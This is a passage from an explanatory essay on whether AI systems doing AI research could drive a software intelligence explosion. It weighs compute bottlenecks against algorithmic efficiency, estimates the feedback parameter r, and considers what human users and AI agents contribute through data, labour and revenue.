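It is also unclear how much of the progress so far came from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency across the whole process of developing a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold. The compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so extra compute has contributed more than better algorithms by the first estimate but less by the second. Chan and colleagues warn that the two contributions are hard to separate because compute and algorithmic efficiency grew together, so some gains credited to algorithms may have depended on larger training runs. Neither estimate measures how much of the work on algorithms was done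 by AI.

### Whether scarce compute would stop the loop

A company can add AI researchers much faster than it can add chips, which the researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. If 20 million AI researchers had to share the same machines, most would be idle much of the time.

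More efficient software might not let a company run more experiments. If a new algorithm needs half as much compute as the old one, the company can train a more powerful model on the same chips. But if an experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest models to be informative, experiments must grow too, and the company can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which suggests that a software explosion is impossible under this condition.

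Some evidence suggests that scale matters. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so a small experiment could have missed its importance. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. In that case, capability would reach a ceiling if the number of chips stopped growing, however clever the AI researchers were.

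The opposing argument is that researchers can learn a great deal from small experiments. They already use small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, and AI systems could find better ways to do this. AI systems could also look for improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools for an existing model. Past progress may have favoured large models simply because companies were buying more chips each year and wanted algorithms that suited the growing supply. With a fixed number of chips, AI systems would have reason to look for different algorithms.

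The disagreement makes a large difference to r. Suppose researchers account for one-third of research effort and experiments for two-thirds, in line with an estimate that salaries made up a third of the cost of developing models. If experiments can stay the same size, better software lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers, and r remains about 1.39. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, only the number of researchers rises, so r falls to a third of that, about 0.46, and the software loop would slow down by itself. This calculation assumes that Ho and Whitfill's estimates reflect researchers and chips growing together, as they did in the past.

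TasteVal's result supports the optimists, since an AI system that needs fewer experiments gets more out of each chip. If this efficiency kept doubling every three months, a year of progress would help as much as having 16 times as many chips for experiments. But even a perfect researcher has to run some minimum number of experiments, and nobody knows how close the best models are to that minimum. TasteVal also did not test whether good choices in small experiments lead to improvements in the largest models.

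The pessimists' argument is sound if experiments must grow, but there is little evidence that they must. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how easily companies can replace compute with research labour, but their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make the experiment cheaper.

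### What users add to this loop

The software loop can start without new users and could continue without them for some time. A company needs a capable model, chips, electricity and enough money, which investors can supply. It could also free chips for research by turning customers away. If half its compute serves customers, turning them all away would double its research compute, but only once, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for future chips.

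If scarce compute stops the software loop, money becomes the most important thing users supply, because it can buy more chips. AI systems that couldn't keep improving themselves on a fixed number of chips could do so as the number grows. Progress would then depend on the speed of manufacturing and construction.

Users' data matter less for AI research. An AI system can change a training program, run it and see whether the result is better, without feedback from users. The same is true of much mathematics and programming. But in biology, improvements may depend on feedback from the physical world, which is slower and more expensive. In medicine, teaching or management, a developer needs to know what happened to the patient, the pupil or the company.

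The variety of users' tasks matters for a related reason. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The software loop can continue if only the narrow ones improve. A company's ability to do AI research could therefore grow explosively while its models improved much more slowly at other work, such as running a hospital ward. Users with varied tasks would show the company where its models fail.

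This advantage might not last. An AI system that is very good at improving algorithms could discover how to make models learn a new job from a few examples, and the company would then need far fewer users to make its models broadly capable. Users may matter most after AI can improve itself at narrow tasks but before it can learn other tasks almost as quickly as a person can.

### AI agents as users

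An AI service eventually runs out of new human users, but AI agents could also use it by asking it questions, giving it tasks and adding tools for others. 80,000 Hours reports that algorithms have recently become three times as efficient each year. If that continues, a company could run three times as many agents on the same chips each year, so ten million agents would become 270 million after three years. An intelligence explosion might produce the same amount of progress in one year.

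With AI agents, the number of people no longer limits the supply of labour and ideas. But each agent has to run on someone's computer, whereas a person who joins the network may bring one. More agents therefore compete for the same chips unless the software becomes more efficient or somebody buys more hardware.

The benefit of the extra agents is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's estimates imply that 1% more research labour speeds up AI progress by about 1.4%. In the experiments with large teams of agents, the same increase gave about 0.26% and 0.04%. Those teams worked on one task for a few hours, while a field can pursue thousands of separate projects for years, so the value for AI research is probably higher than 0.26%. But 1.4% seems too high for millions of copies of the same model, which tend to produce similar ideas and make similar mistakes.

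Agents can supply data too, especially where a program can check the results. They are less useful for finding out what people want. An agent that invents a request for a holiday itinerary can test whether the flights connect, but not whether a family enjoyed the trip.

Agents also don't have money of their own. If a company's agent pays another company's agent to check a contract, the money still comes from people or firms that want the contract. But agents can raise how much each human customer is willing to spend. 80,000 Hours suggests that a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it did the work of a skilled employee. A firm with ten staff might then pay for a thousand agents, and AI companies' revenue could keep growing after the number of human users had stopped growing.

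Revenue would eventually hit other limits. Each additional agent has to produce more value than it costs, and 80,000 Hours imagines a point where everyone has the equivalent of a hundred experts checking every small decision. Extra chips would then no longer pay for themselves, unless robots let the agents do physical work too. The size of the economy also limits revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $105 billion in August 2026, and six more triplings would bring that to about $77 trillion, most of the world's present output.
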